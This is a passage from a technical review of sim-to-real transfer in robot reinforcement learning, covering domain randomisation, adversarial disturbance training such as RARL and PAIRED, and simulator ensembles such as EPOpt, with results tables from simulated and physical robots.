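| SimOpt | Repeated trials, partial observations | Solved every task without noise; struggled on the humanoid with noise or wrongly fixed parameters |
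| BayRn | Repeated trials, measured reward | Best on the hopper with a wrongly fixed parameter; poor with 8 or more parameters; not run on the humanoid |
| DROID | Recorded actions and observations | Worked on the hopper; unstable on harder bodies |
| DROPO | Recorded actions and complete states | Solved every task from a single recording, with or without noise; best overall with wrongly fixed parameters |

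DROPO's lead has some caveats. A simulated robot provides its complete state, which a real one rarely does. DROPO also needed more computation and tuning than the other methods, each result averages only three runs, and three of the five people who ran the benchmark had developed DROPO. SimOpt's failures show the risk of collecting data with the current policy, since one bad policy can spoil the next fit.

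### Guarantees for offline domain randomisation

Offline domain randomisation means fitting the distribution to existing recordings before training begins, as DROPO does. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, ask whether the fitted distribution approaches the truth as the recordings accumulate. For N recorded transitions from state sᵢ to s′ᵢ after action aᵢ, they study the distribution p that solves

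maximise over p: Σᵢ log E[ P_ξ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ], with ξ drawn from p,

where p is again a normal distribution. They assume that some setting ξ⋆ reproduces the real world exactly. Under four further conditions, they prove that the fitted mean converges in probability to ξ⋆ and the fitted covariance to zero:

- The transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with ξ.
- The search covers a bounded set of parameters.
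- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution in the search. A weaker condition on very improbable transitions is also enough.
- The recordings identify ξ⋆, meaning that no other distribution in the search predicts the recorded situations equally well.

The proof compares the average log-likelihood of the data with its expected value. The expected value is highest only at the true parameters, because any other distribution predicts some recorded situations less well. With enough data, the two quantities are close for every distribution in the search at once, so the parameters that best fit the data must lie near the true ones. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as p changes, the estimate converges almost surely, meaning that with probability one it eventually comes close to ξ⋆ and stays there.

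Fitting the randomisation distribution addresses a weakness in Chen and colleagues' bound for infinitely many candidates, which becomes useless when wide ranges rarely produce a simulator close to the real world. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fitted distribution eventually puts more than half its probability within any chosen distance of ξ⋆. They also tighten the bound for a finite set of clearly different candidates, so that it grows with log H instead of (log H)³, where H is the length of the task.

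The convergence theorems don't specify how much data is enough, and they bound the error of the distribution, not the policy's loss. If several settings fit the recordings equally well, the estimate converges only to the set of those settings. Recordings of a robot standing still, for example, contain little information about how its motors behave at speed. If no setting reproduces the real world, the estimate converges to whichever distributions fit best, and a policy trained on them may still fail.

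The fitted spread is also not a safety margin, because it doesn't automatically widen when there are few recordings. The formula averages over ξ separately for each transition, so the spread reflects how much the parameters seem to vary from step to step. If the spread shrinks to zero, domain randomisation becomes ordinary system identification. Early in the benchmark, DROID's fitted variance repeatedly shrank to almost nothing.

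### The Laikago study

Before fitting a randomisation range, an engineer can check whether the policy already tolerates the simulator's errors. Xie and colleagues did this with the Laikago robot in the main experimental test of whether dynamics randomisation is necessary. Another team had found that policies for similar gaits failed on the Laikago unless they were adapted on the hardware.

Xie and colleagues gave the policy a rough sketch of each gait, and the policy learned corrections to the joint angles. A feedback controller then converted the target angle q_target of each joint into a torque:

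torque = k_p × (q_target − q) − k_d × q̇,

where q is the joint's actual angle and q̇ its speed. The gain k_p sets how stiffly the joint follows its target. They used a soft gain of 40 and gave the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. The policy had no memory, and its training included no dynamics randomisation.

Policies for walking, trotting (diagonally opposite legs swing together) and pacing (both legs on one side swing together) all transferred to the robot. Xie and colleagues then made conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds. They tested three policies per gait in simulation and reported the mean and standard deviation, but tested only one per gait on the robot to avoid damaging the hardware.

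| Limit tolerated | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 ± 3 kg | 10 kg | 20 ± 3 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest motor gain | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |
| Delay | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11 ± 1° | 4° | 13 ± 1° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6 ± 0° | 6° | 11 ± 0° | 6° |

These margins were much larger than the known errors. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically accurate to within 5%, and the real delay was usually under 4 ms. The simulator was less reliable on slopes, since the real robot could climb only 4° with either gait.

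Xie and colleagues next changed two design choices to resemble those of the earlier team. They trained pacing policies without the velocity estimate and trotting policies with a stiff gain of 160, each with and without randomisation. The random ranges were 0.8 to 1.2 times the default mass, 0.5 to 1.5 times the default moments of inertia, up to 20 above or below the default gain, and a delay of 0 to 20 ms. The tolerances below come from simulation, again with three policies per row, and the last column gives the outcome on the robot.

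| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Uphill / downhill slope | Transferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | 13 ± 1° / 11 ± 0° | Yes |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 ± 0 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | 4 ± 0° / 7 ± 0° | No |
| Pace, no velocity, randomised | 9 ± 4 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | 4 ± 1° / 9 ± 1° | No |
| Trot, original design | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | 11 ± 1° / 6 ± 0° | Yes |
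| Trot, stiff gain | 18 ± 12 | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 ± 0° / 5 ± 3° | No |
| Trot, stiff gain, randomised | 8 ± 1 | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | 12 ± 1° / 1 ± 0° | No |

Randomisation more than doubled the tolerated delay but did not fix either design. Without velocity feedback, the robot couldn't control its sideways motion and often fell, even after training with sideways pushes. With stiff gains, it sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the foot was still in the air when the policy acted as if it were on the ground. A soft joint lags behind its target, so the target acts more like a force command and the exact moment of contact matters less.

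For the pace, randomisation also halved the mass the robot could carry, even though mass was one of the randomised parameters. The policies had become robust to delays that the real robot didn't have, which made them worse at other things. When Xie and colleagues added the same randomisation to the original trotting design, the top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomising only the delay worked better for its purpose, raising the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 ms in both settings.

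The evidence from hardware is limited. Xie and colleagues don't report success rates on the robot or say how many of the failed policies they tried there. To make their successful design work, they also had to tune the gains by hand, smooth the joint targets and correct the drifting velocity estimate with manual offsets. They expect a larger gap for running and jumping.

The simulator for Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm was badly calibrated, and the arm never succeeded without randomisation. The Laikago's simulator was accurate in the respects that mattered, so its policies had little to gain from randomisation. They also lacked memory, so they had to use a single compromise behaviour for all the varied dynamics. A policy with memory might have lost less speed, but the study didn't test one.

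### Five randomised factors in robot manipulation

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one on simulated demonstrations and tested it in more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The five tasks included ringing a bell, stacking two bowls and placing a cup on a coaster. The model learned to imitate 100 demonstrations for each task and type of randomisation.

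Jin and colleagues randomised five features of the scene, first separately and then together. They usually drew a value once per episode, but for three features they also tried drawing a new value every frame. The table gives the average success rate on the real robot across the five tasks.

| Randomised feature | Once per episode | Every frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% | Not tested |
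| Lighting | 13% | 14% |
| Background textures | 15% | 21% |
| Camera position | 21% | 27% |
| Table height | 27% | Not tested |
| All five | 38% | Not tested |

The two spatial features helped most, although the table height varied by only 3 cm either way and the camera position by at most 1 cm. The real tests varied the table's texture, the lighting, the objects and their positions, but not the table height or camera position. Spatial variation may have helped because the simulated camera and table never matched the real ones exactly, and an error of a centimetre can make a gripper miss. But the ranking depends on the chosen ranges, and Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a wider range of lighting, for instance, would have helped more.

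Changing the background or camera position in every frame added about six percentage points on average. Jin and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from relying on a fixed scene. The number of examples probably matters too. A demonstration of the bell task lasts about 85 steps, so 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 backgrounds if the background changes once per demonstration, but up to 8,500 if it changes every frame. Tobin and colleagues' network also needed many different textures. Jin and colleagues kept the table height fixed within each episode because moving the table during a grasp would change the task.

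In this study, unlike the Laikago one, adding more kinds of randomisation kept improving the results. The colour of a tablecloth doesn't affect which movement is right, so a model can learn to ignore it without becoming cautious. The features also addressed errors that were actually present. Still, the average was a modest 38%, ranging from 12% for hitting a block with a hammer to 63% for stacking bowls.

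Jin and colleagues also tested how realistic the simulator has to be, with all five features randomised. Replacing ray tracing with simple rendering cut average success on the robot from 38% to 15%. Removing almost all friction and reducing gravity to a two-hundredth of its normal strength cut it only to 30%. Realistic images mattered more than realistic physics for these slow tabletop tasks, and randomising friction would probably have achieved little.

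Transfer also improved without randomisation. Jin and colleagues trained another version of the model by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in an unrandomised simulator, and its average success on the real robot rose from 6% to 33%. Adding randomisation to the reinforcement learning raised it to 43%.

### Measuring the robot or widening the range

Engineers with limited time on a robot can measure it first and randomise less. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this choice in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum as the "real" system. Its mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5 were hidden, and the initial guess for both was 1.0. They applied random torques for 0 to 50 runs, estimated the two parameters from noisy readings, and trained a policy on values within a chosen percentage of the estimates. They repeated each combination of run count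 and percentage ten times.

Returns in this task are negative, so closer to zero is better. Without any measurement or randomisation, the average return was −771. Ten measurement runs raised it to −344, and fifty raised it to −337. Once Rizvi and Tomar had any measurements, randomising within 20% of the estimates lowered the return by 18 to 35 points, and randomising within 50% lowered it by 165 to 198.

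Rizvi and Tomar also trained policies without measurements on the full plausible range, from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters. This range contained the true values, but each policy had to control very different pendulums, and the average return on the true one was only −749. The wide range may also have needed more than the fixed 75,000 training steps, and they don't mention giving the policy a memory, which might have let it identify the pendulum it was controlling.

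Policies trained on estimates from the measurements did far better than those trained on the full range, even though 50 runs had reduced the combined error in mass and length only from 1.12 to 0.64. Without measurements, randomisation did help when Rizvi and Tomar made the initial guess worse by setting the true values to 2.5 and 2.0.

Despite the paper's title, randomisation doesn't compete with measurement for robot time, because it takes place in simulation. The experiment is better understood as a test of how much to randomise after a given amount of measurement. For this pendulum the best amount was none, but its training simulator used the correct equations and had only two unknown numbers. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when the simulator lacks a real mechanism, because measuring mass or length can't correct that. Trials on OpenAI's robot hand support this,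 since success depended heavily on training with crude versions of effects that the simulator lacked.

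## Adversarial training against disturbances

Domain randomisation needs a list of the parameters that might be wrong. Robust control, a branch of control engineering, offers a way to train without one. The simulator's errors are treated as an extra force on the system, and the aim is to find a controller that works under every force up to some limit.

Take a cart on a level track, pushed by a motor with force u. The simulator assumes a mass m, but the real mass is m′. The real cart accelerates at u/m′, and the simulated cart would do the same if an extra force w acted on it:

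u/m′ = (u + w)/m, so w = (m/m′ − 1)u.

If the real cart is 25% heavier than assumed, w = −0.2u, a force one fifth of the motor's, in the opposite direction. A motor that has lost a fifth of its torque because of a low battery gives the same w. A controller that can handle every force up to a fifth of the motor's maximum can therefore handle both errors, and others that nobody anticipated.

This protection can make the controller more cautious than it needs to be, because the set of all forces up to the limit also contains patterns that neither error could produce, such as a push that opposes the motor at one moment and helps it at the next.

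### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a training method with two neural networks. The protagonist, with policy μ, controls the robot. The adversary, with policy ν, pushes on chosen points of the robot's body. At each step, both receive the state s and choose their actions, a for the protagonist and w for the adversary, and the next state depends on both. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game. The objective is to

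maximise over μ: the minimum over ν of E[ Σ r(s, a, w) ].

This is worst-case training with a particular uncertainty set. The adversary chooses a new force at every step, in response to what the robot is doing, rather than one value of friction or mass for the whole episode.

The algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. With the adversary fixed, the program runs episodes and updates the protagonist to raise its return.
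3. With the protagonist fixed, the program runs more episodes and updates the adversary to lower that return.
4. The loop goes back to step 2.

The engineer has to set the maximum force. If it is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. As it rises, the protagonist trains on worse episodes, so Pinto and colleagues compare it to the fraction ε in the objective that averages over the worst cases.

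They tested the method on five standard simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving a two-legged "half-cheetah", a three-link swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary pushed on the pendulum, the swimmer's centre, the feet of the hopper and walker, and the feet and torso of the half-cheetah. For each task they trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without.

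Even when tested without disturbances, policies trained against an adversary had a higher average return than those trained without one on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. The best single policies differed less. Training against an adversary raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 on the half-cheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on the walker, and changed it by about 1% or less on the other three tasks.

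Pinto and colleagues then changed the robot's mass in four tasks and the friction in three. They left out the swimmer, which neither change affects much. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their return as mass and friction moved away from the training values, although neither varied in training. This may be because the hopper's adversary, for example, learned to push against gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduces the foot's grip much as a slippery floor would.

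All these tests took place in simulation, and the comparison was with ordinary training, not domain randomisation.

### An adversary that is too strong

Dennis and colleagues showed that training can fail when the adversary's strength isn't well limited. Their adversary applied torques to the joints of a simulated hopper. Over the first 300 rounds of training, its maximum torque rose from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own strength. At full strength, the adversary could make the task impossible, and the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The resulting policy also did badly when they changed the mass and friction.

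Training against a weaker adversary can also go wrong. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) limited the disturbance in simulated driving to 20% of the maximum acceleration and steering. Some policies still became too cautious, and some never recovered from failures early in training. The adversary also became predictable, because the largest disturbance is almost always its best choice in a zero-sum game, so the driving policy learned to handle little besides that disturbance.

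Dennis and colleagues' solution is to reward the adversary for the protagonist's regret instead of its failure. Their algorithm, PAIRED, adds a third network, the antagonist, which attempts the same task as the protagonist. In each round of training:

1. The adversary sets the free parameters of an environment, such as the positions of walls or the forces on a robot.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt this environment several times.
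3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

The adversary earns nothing from an impossible environment, because both agents fail. If the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the adversary earns most from the easiest environment that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist improves, the environments have to become harder, which produces a curriculum.

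Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimises the maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly make the best possible response to it. Neural networks may never reach such an equilibrium, and the antagonist's return is only an estimate of what is achievable. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist has learned to solve a difficult but possible environment, the measured regret is zero and the adversary earns no reward for presenting it.

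The main test used mazes in which the agent could see only its surroundings. Training mazes came from a PAIRED adversary, a zero-sum adversary or random wall placement. The agents then attempted human-designed mazes, with 50 trials per method. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after zero-sum training and none after random placement. In a harder maze, only PAIRED agents reached the goal, in 18% of trials. Random walls almost never form a corridor, so randomisation gave the agents little practice at following one. On the hopper, PAIRED kept the task solvable without a carefully tuned force limit, and its policy coped better with changed mass and friction than the zero-sum policy did.

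### Overfitting to one adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to walk east in a wind from the north or south. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, let w be 1 for a north wind and −1 for a south wind, let x be how far the robot leans north, and let the score be −(x − w)².

The best lean against a north wind is x = 1, which scores 0. The adversary then switches to a south wind, and the score drops to −4. The robot learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and this cycle can repeat forever. Standing upright scores −1 in either wind, which is the best worst-case score available, but alternating training never settles there and leaves the robot prepared for only one of the two winds whenever it stops.

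Vinitsky and colleagues train the robot against several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. With one adversary for each wind, the average score is −(x² + 1), so the upright robot now scores best. No term in the objective forces the adversaries to differ. But they start from different random parameters, and if the robot prepares too narrowly for one, another can gain by pushing in a different direction.

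A test for overfitting swapped adversaries between separate training runs. A policy trained against one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries did about as well against unfamiliar adversaries as against their own.

They also compared the method with domain randomisation on three simulated robots. Each robot's first row in the table gives the average reward when mass and friction varied over the ranges used to train the randomised policy. The second row gives the average reward when different parts of the body had very high or very low friction, a condition not included in any policy's training.

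| Robot and test | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training ranges | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, new friction patterns | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah, training ranges | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-cheetah, new friction patterns | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
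| Ant (four legs), training ranges | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant (four legs), new friction patterns | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of adversaries was clearly better than training against one on the hopper and half-cheetah, but made little difference on the ant. Randomisation was the most robust method on the hopper and ant. On the half-cheetah it did worse than ordinary training, because the policy learned to handle very low friction at the expense of performance at other friction levels. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomisation became the most robust method there too.

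The advantage of a population is therefore that nobody has to choose those ranges well. But the adversarial methods also used some of this knowledge, since Vinitsky and colleagues selected the training settings using the tests with varied mass and friction. With total practice held constant, the hopper's robustness rose up to three adversaries and then began to fall, possibly because each adversary got less training.

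A policy trained against a population of opponents can also be defeated. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured how long a new adversary had to train before it could beat a policy in two simple competitive games. Larger populations were associated with longer training times for the adversary.

### Anticipating the adversary's response

Another way to stop the robot leaning back and forth is to make it anticipate how the wind will change. If it leans by x, the worst wind comes from the other side and the score is −(|x| + 1)², which is highest at x = 0. A game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. This describes deployment well, because engineers fix the policy before it runs in the real world.

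Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build this anticipation into the protagonist's update. Let θ be the protagonist's parameters, ψ the adversary's, and ψ⋆(θ) the adversary's best response. The protagonist follows the total derivative of its return:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dψ⋆/dθ)(∂J/∂ψ).

Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term accounts for how the adversary will react. It needs second derivatives, and their number grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the method requires a lot of computation for large networks. The method is also guaranteed to converge only locally.

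Huang and colleagues change the adversary's objective as well. The adversary maximises

α × (−J(θ, ψ)) + (1 − α) × J⋆(ψ),

where J⋆(ψ) is the best return possible under the adversary's disturbances, estimated by training another agent. With α = 1 this is the zero-sum game. With α = 0.5 the adversary maximises regret, as in PAIRED, and with α = 0 it simply makes the task easy.

In a simulated highway task, the protagonist had to merge from a ramp while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. Within about 20 rounds, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane, and the protagonist learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and then move quickly to the far lane. It also scored much better when Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness.

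They studied α in a simulated moon landing, where the adversary delayed the lander's commands by up to ten steps. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 gave the most robust policies. At α = 0 the policies were not robust, and at 0.6 and 1 they were too cautious. With α fixed at 0.5, the anticipating update gave steadier training than two alternating methods, so the new objective doesn't account for all of the improvement. These results come from five training runs per method, and none of the methods did well when the delay exceeded four steps.

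### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, discourage large forces by dividing by them. Let c be a cost that the controller wants to keep low, such as the squared angle of a pendulum. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises,

E[ Σ γᵏ cₖ ] / E[ Σ γᵏ ‖wₖ‖² ],

where k counts the time steps. If the adversary doubles its force, the denominator quadruples, so the change pays only if the cost more than quadruples. The idea comes from robust control, which measures how strongly a system amplifies disturbances, but Lee and Lee don't claim the formal guarantees of that field.

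Lee and Lee train with the logarithm of the ratio, which is a difference of two terms and makes the updates more stable. Without changes, the ratio would reward an adversary for shrinking its force almost to zero, because some cost remains even without any force. Lee and Lee add 1 to the averages that scale the updates, which weakens this incentive. They also keep a fixed maximum force, so the ratio doesn't remove the need to choose a limit.

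They tested the method on two simulated pendulums, with 20 training runs per method. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) for a single pendulum on a cart under three conditions: no disturbance, a constant sideways force of 6, and the worst combination of pole and cart masses. During training, the adversaries could push with a force of at most 2.5.

| Training method | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
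|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomised masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Zero-sum adversary (Pinto and colleagues' method) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversary with the ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

On this easy task, the zero-sum adversary gave almost no improvement over ordinary training. Randomising the masses gave the lowest cost when the masses were wrong and the highest under the strong force. The ratio method was not the best in any column, although Lee and Lee found no statistically clear difference between it and the best alternative.

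The ratio did much better on a double pendulum, where two linked poles balance on the cart and a fall ends the episode. Under a force of 4, its policies fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other five methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, just above the training limit of 5, its policies fell in 78% of episodes, compared with 87% to 100% for the others. The ratio also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, it was among the worst.

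Lee and Lee tested whether random pushes would work as well as learned ones. On the double pendulum, random pushes were the best alternative at forces up to 2, but at a force of 2 their cost was 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the ratio. Averaged over the nine combinations of masses, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. A learned adversary was therefore more useful against steady forces than against errors in mass. On the single pendulum, the random forces exceeded the adversary's limit about 40% of the time, which may partly explain why they did so badly there.

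### A test on physical pendulums

The best hardware comparison is in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021). The controller had to swing up and balance each of two pendulums, one on a cart and the other hanging from the end of a horizontal arm turned by a motor (a Furuta pendulum).

Their method learns a value function V(s), the total reward that the controller can expect from each state s. The worst small disturbance then follows from a formula, so no second network needs training. If the disturbance may change the state's motion by at most α, the worst choice is

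w = −α ∇V / ‖∇V‖,

which pushes the system in the direction in which its expected reward falls fastest. The method needs equations of motion, which engineers can write down for a pendulum but not easily for a hand holding a cube.

Lutter and colleagues set separate limits for disturbances to the state, the motor command, the observation and the physical parameters, and allowed the parameters to be wrong by up to 15%. A single adversary with one large limit could cover all four, but it would also include combinations of disturbances that no real error produces and make the controller too cautious.

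The same limits can still suit one algorithm but be too large for another. When training used states from across the whole range of motion, the controller learned both tasks. When training used only states that the current controller had reached, the adversary kept the pendulum from balancing, so the controller never received the reward for balancing it. Smaller limits solved the problem.

For the physical tests, they attached weights to the pendulums or moved the centre of mass to imitate a lighter pendulum. They compared their controller against the same method without adversaries, and against standard deep reinforcement learning with and without domain randomisation. The robust controller kept the pendulum closest to the desired motion on both machines. Its swing-up barely changed as weights were added, while the other controllers got worse. On the cart, the robust controller failed slightly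 more often with a heavier pendulum because of play in the cart's gears.

The comparison with randomisation does not isolate the adversary's effect, because the two approaches also used different learning algorithms. Even without adversaries, Lutter and colleagues' method was about as robust as deep reinforcement learning with randomisation. Comparing their method with and without adversaries is fairer, and in that comparison the adversaries helped. In simulation, however, they reduced the average reward for the Furuta pendulum's motion from −22.3 to −37.0.

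The robust controller succeeded by reacting more forcefully to small errors. On the cart, this overcame static friction and kept the cart in the centre of the track, while the other controllers let it drift back and forth. On the Furuta pendulum, small delays in the control loop made the motor switch rapidly between strong commands in opposite directions, so the pendulum shook while balancing. The balancing phase accounted for about 90% of the robust controller's penalty for motor effort, compared with 10% for the version trained without adversaries.

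### Safety and efficiency in simulated driving

Ma and colleagues' driving study was less favourable to adversarial training. They compared ordinary training with four adversarial methods, using a simulated car that had to stay in its lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road.

The first choice was whether to give the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbance below the maximum. Early in training, the car fails whatever the adversary does, so the adversary does best by disturbing the car gently and collecting the bonus. Later, gentle disturbances no longer make the car fail, and the adversary does better by giving up the bonus and using stronger ones. The second choice was whether each side trained against its opponent's latest policy or against an average of the opponent's past policies. Like a population of adversaries, averaging keeps the car from preparing for only the latest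 disturbance.

Ma and colleagues tested each policy in 500 drives per condition. They measured safety by how often the car left the road, and efficiency by the reward for speed, smoothness and staying in the correct lane. In two tests they changed the car, either by limiting how fast the steering could turn, a limit they had observed on a real test vehicle, or by changing the distance between the axles.

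With those changes, most of the adversarial methods were less safe and less efficient than ordinary training. Only the combination of the bonus and averaging was safer, with a slightly lower reward. It also never left the road when Ma and colleagues trained a new adversary against it, whereas the ordinary policy deteriorated quickly. They didn't drive the real vehicle with any of these policies or include domain randomisation.

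### Errors that a force can and cannot imitate

A force adversary is a good substitute for errors that moderately change a robot's acceleration, such as wind, drag, weak motors and modest errors in mass or friction, as long as it can push where the error acts. Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed directly on the feet, and one adversary was enough to help with changes in friction. But Vinitsky and colleagues let theirs act only through the robot's own motors, and one adversary helped little. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the conflicting results.

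Randomisation handles large errors in a known parameter better than an adversary does. In the cart example, an adversary with a quarter of the motor's strength covers real masses from 0.8 to 1.33 times the assumed one. To cover a cart with half the assumed mass, the adversary must be as strong as the motor, and it can then cancel the motor completely. Randomising the mass lets the policy train on the light cart without also training on a cart that can't move.

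Delay is a worse fit. If the motor responds after a time d, it applies the old command u(t − d) instead of u(t), which is equivalent to an extra force of

w = u(t − d) − u(t).

The force error caused by delay is zero while the command is constant, but it can reach twice the motor's maximum force when the command has just reversed, so its size depends on the controller. Training against forces encouraged Lutter and colleagues' controller to react strongly, which made it more sensitive to delay and caused the Furuta pendulum to shake. Engineers can avoid this problem by including delay in training. Huang and colleagues let the adversary choose the delay, and the Laikago robot tolerated longer delays after training with randomised ones.

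## Ensembles of simulators and of learned dynamics models

Engineers use ensembles, or groups of models, in two ways. They use them to vary a policy's training conditions, so that it can't rely on the errors of any single model. They also use them to measure uncertainty. If models trained on the same recordings predict different outcomes for an action, at least some are wrong, and the policy can learn to avoid that action.

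### EPOpt, step by step

EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, varies training by using an ensemble of ordinary physics simulators with different parameters ξ, drawn from a distribution p. It aims to maximise the average return over the worst fraction ε of these simulators.

1. The program draws 240 simulators from p and runs the current policy once in each, for up to 1,000 steps.
2. It sorts the 240 runs by return and keeps the worst fraction ε.
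3. It updates the policy on those runs only, then returns to step 1.
4. Once the policy has trained, the engineers try it on the target system, adjust p to fit what they recorded, and train again.

With ε = 0.1, each update uses the worst tenth of the runs, which is 24 runs. These don't correspond exactly to the worst tenth of simulators, because a run in an easy simulator can also go badly through an unlucky start. Learning was unstable when ε was small from the beginning, because the policy had too few successful runs to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the runs for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst fraction for the next 100.

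The method was tested on a simulated one-legged hopper. The torso's mass varied from 3 to 9, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied. The table gives the returns of several policies over a grid of these parameters.

| Training | Average | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
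| ε = 1 (all runs) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the simulator nearly doubled the average return, even when training didn't focus on bad runs. Training on the worst tenth of runs (ε = 0.1) then doubled the 10th percentile of return and lowered the average by only 5%. Training on the worst half didn't help, and training on the worst twentieth lowered both the average and the 10th percentile, perhaps because each update then used only 12 runs. On a simulated half-cheetah, the policy trained with ε = 0.1 also did well across the whole range of simulators.

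Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested a policy on variation that the ensemble left out. They fixed the torso's mass at 6 in every training simulator, varied the other three parameters, and then ran the policy with other masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. This is a fairly mild test, because the simulators still modelled mass and only had its value wrong, whereas a simulator that leaves out the battery lacks a mechanism.

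Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. The program draws candidate settings ξᵢ from some distribution g and gives each a weight

wᵢ ∝ [ p(ξᵢ) / g(ξᵢ) ] × Πₜ P_ξᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

so a setting gets a large weight if it was plausible beforehand and makes the recorded transitions probable. The new p is a normal distribution that fits the weighted settings. In one test, the target hopper's mass and friction lay far from the original p. After five recorded runs, the policy could hop for a whole episode without falling, and after eleven it performed well. Reinforcement learning directly on the target would have needed more than 20,000 runs. But the target was another simulation, so none of these tests shows that EPOpt works on a physical robot.

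EPOpt is also wasteful, since it discards 90% of its runs when ε = 0.1, as Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019) point out in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*. They fit a simple formula for how the return depends on the parameters, then train the policy only in the simulators where the formula predicts the lowest returns. Each update needs 24 runs to fit the formula and 24 to train on, for a total of 48 instead of EPOpt's 240. When they varied only the torso's mass, the resulting policies came close to or exceeded EPOpt's best reported performance in all but one case.

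### Where an ensemble is the same as domain randomisation

With ε = 1, EPOpt is domain randomisation, because it trains on every run. With a smaller ε, it samples the same range of simulated conditions but trains the policy to improve its average return on the worst fraction ε of runs.

An ensemble with a fixed list of members trains the policy in the same few simulators throughout, whereas domain randomisation can draw a new simulator for every episode, so a long training run covers most of the distribution.

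The difference is larger when the members are neural networks trained on recordings. These networks don't need a list of parameters that might be wrong, and they can reproduce effects nobody thought of, such as a weak battery, if the recordings contain them.

### Training a policy across learned models

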